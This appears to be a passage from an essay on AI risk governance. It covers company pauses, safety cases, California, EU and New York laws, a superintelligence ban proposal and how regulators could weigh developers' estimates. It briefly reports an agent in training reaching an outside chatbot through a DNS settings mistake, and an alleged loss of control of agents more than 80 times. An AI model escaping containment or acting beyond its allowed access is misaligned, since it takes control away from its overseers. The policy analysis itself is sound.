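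On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards rather than shelving the model, and two days later Greg Brockman presented Astra at a briefing.

The second pause, in September, came after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot by exploiting a mistake in the settings of the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI investigated and added barriers in two independent layers, so that one mistake would no longer be enough to give an agent outside access.

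These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop for a short time and fix specific problems, but weaker evidence that it would stop for long. OpenAI decided when to pause, what to fix and when to resume, and nobody outside the company had to agree. It paused because of a dangerous capability and a failure of containment, not because the chance of success had fallen.

Anthropic did not follow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Citing a 186-page risk report, it argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither company was stopping altogether. It adds that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because much of it dated from 2023, when the dangers were largely theoretical. Anthropic may have been right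 about its own models, but two companies with similar technology reached opposite conclusions by their own standards, and no independent body could say which was correct.

### Google DeepMind and safety cases

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all set capability thresholds that call for stronger protection, according to METR's comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. An internal governance body decides whether the case is adequate, but DeepMind set no minimum chance of success. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

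A safety case begins with a claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The developer of the medicine model might claim that nobody could use it to make a biological weapon. The smaller claims would be that the developer had removed the most dangerous data, that the model refuses dangerous requests, and that monitors would catch anyone who got past the refusals. A reviewer could then challenge each of these. The claim about monitors would be weak, for example, if they had never faced a skilled attacker. For training runs, OpenAI wants safety cases to cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of past misbehaviour.

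Even an excellent safety case does not show that a model will do any good. Saunders thinks this would be acceptable in an ideal world, where developers could prove the risk was acceptably low regardless of the benefits. He doubts anyone will understand AI well enough to prove this, so he expects approvers to need a "safety-benefits analysis" instead.

If a safety case shows that failure would be harmless, as with the factory repair system, the approver can leave the developer to judge the chance of success. If a serious risk remains, the approver needs to know how likely the benefits are.

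### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to the largest developers, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Catastrophic risk includes a material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

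In the European Union, the AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. A company that signs must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if the model stays within it. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties.

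New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

| Law | What a large developer must do | Does a government approve the model first? |
|---|---|---|
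| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Assess and reduce the risks, judge whether they are acceptable, and send a report to the EU's AI Office | No, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model |
| RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety plan, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |

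None of these laws requires a minimum chance of success, or even an estimate of that chance. They focus on danger, as the rules for rocket launches do, but unlike those rules they give regulators no numerical risk limit to check in advance, and they leave most of the judgement to the developer. The EU code comes closest to a real approval rule, because under it a company should not proceed when the risk is unacceptable, but the company sets the acceptable level.

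Governments can also act after something goes wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. The state also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than AI. If the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to adopt particular safeguards, which might work better than a fine. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for prior approval when the first serious failure could be irreversible.

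In its public policy agenda, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and supported SB 813, a California bill on independent safety assessments. Independent assessors would supply much of the expertise a public approver needs, but someone would still need the power to refuse permission.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, signed it, and the number of signatories later passed 100,000.

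The first condition resembles a success condition whose goal is safe development, but it depends on agreement among scientists instead of a probability. The second is a form of collective consent. The ban would end only when both conditions were met, so neither scientists nor the public could lift it without the other's support.

The statement also reverses the burden of proof. SB 53 lets a developer proceed unless it breaks a rule, while under the statement nobody may proceed until others are satisfied. The statement's rule is a better starting point for a decision that could kill everyone, because the people at risk could not correct a mistake.

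The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus, or how much agreement is enough. Experts' estimates of the danger differ so much that a strict reading could make the ban permanent, while a loose one could allow superintelligence over the objections of a large minority. A government could make the condition more precise by appointing a panel of scientists from many countries, none of whom work for an AI developer. It could then lift the ban only if, say, nine-tenths of them estimated the risk of catastrophe to be below a stated cap.

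A ban on development might also prevent scientists from building systems close to superintelligence, and they may not be able to agree that superintelligence is safe until they can study such systems. Supporters of the ban can reply that weaker models still offer plenty to study. If those models don't provide enough evidence, the lack of consensus is a good reason not to build something more powerful.

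The proposal applies only to superintelligence, so it would not stop the medicine model. That seems right, even though the model could cause a disaster. Waiting for a worldwide consensus before every risky project would deprive too many patients of treatment, and a regulator with a risk cap could deal with the danger.

### Four roles for the developer's estimate

Whoever approves a project must decide what to do with the developer's own estimate. The approver could base the decision on it alone, make it one requirement among several, weigh it alongside other evidence, or refuse to consider it.

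The argument for letting the developer's estimate decide approval is that the developer knows the most and can decide quickly. This works well for the repair system, whose backers lose their own money if the developer is wrong. It also makes sense for small experiments on properly isolated computers, because there are too many for a regulator to approve each one. But when a project endangers outsiders, the developer can benefit from overstating its chance of success. If the rule requires an 80% chance, a developer that believes the chance is 60% can simply report 80%.

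Requiring a high enough estimate from the developer, without treating it as sufficient for approval, makes use of people's tendency not to exaggerate their own weaknesses. If the developer of the medicine model admits that it has only a 5% chance of success, the approver has little reason to be more hopeful. The requirement also makes a named executive commit to a figure that people can check later. But it penalizes honesty. Under the 15% threshold derived earlier from a 1% risk cap, a candid developer who says 14% is rejected, while a rival with the same prospects who says 16% remains eligible.

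An independent approver can avoid this by treating the estimate as evidence. Suppose that the developer claims an 80% chance of success and a 1% risk of catastrophe. After correcting for the record of comparable projects and for unrecognised dangers, the approver settles on 50% and 5%. With the usual values, the project's expected value changes from

(0.80 × 100) − (0.01 × 1,000) − 5 = +65

to

(0.50 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000) − 5 = −5

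so a project that looked excellent is no longer worth doing. Giving more weight to developers with accurate records also rewards them for being right instead of for sounding confident.

This approach needs an approver with skilled staff, full access to the model and no financial interest in the decision. An approver that doesn't meet these conditions will tend to accept the developer's number because it has nothing better. Independent approvers have biases too. The public will blame a regulator for a disaster it allowed, but may never hear about the patients who would have benefited from a project it refused. A legislature can partly correct this by requiring the regulator to publish what it expects the public to lose from each refusal as well as each approval.

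Refusing to consider the developer's estimate protects the approver from anchoring, the tendency of people who hear a number to stay close to it even when they know it may be biased. The approver would still see every test result and every failure, but not the developer's overall probability, so the developer would gain nothing by inflating it. Similarly, the FDA relies on trial results when it decides whether a company can sell a drug. The case for excluding the estimate is strongest just before release, when there is plenty of direct evidence, and much weaker before training, when the developer's judgement is some of the best evidence available. It would also be absurd to ignore a developer who privately thought the risk of catastrophe was 5%.

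The third role is best for projects that endanger outsiders, but it can include parts of the second and fourth. Like the outside forecasters, the approver should make its own estimate before it sees the developer's. If the developer puts the risk above the cap, or admits that success is too unlikely to justify the danger, the project should stop until the developer can show what has changed.

The approver should also give the estimate less weight as the project advances. Before the medicine model exists, the approver has little evidence except the developer's forecast and the record of similar projects. When the developer applies to release the model, outside chemists can test whether it designs useful drugs, and security experts can try to get it to help with a weapon. If their results conflict with the developer's forecast, the approver should believe the results.
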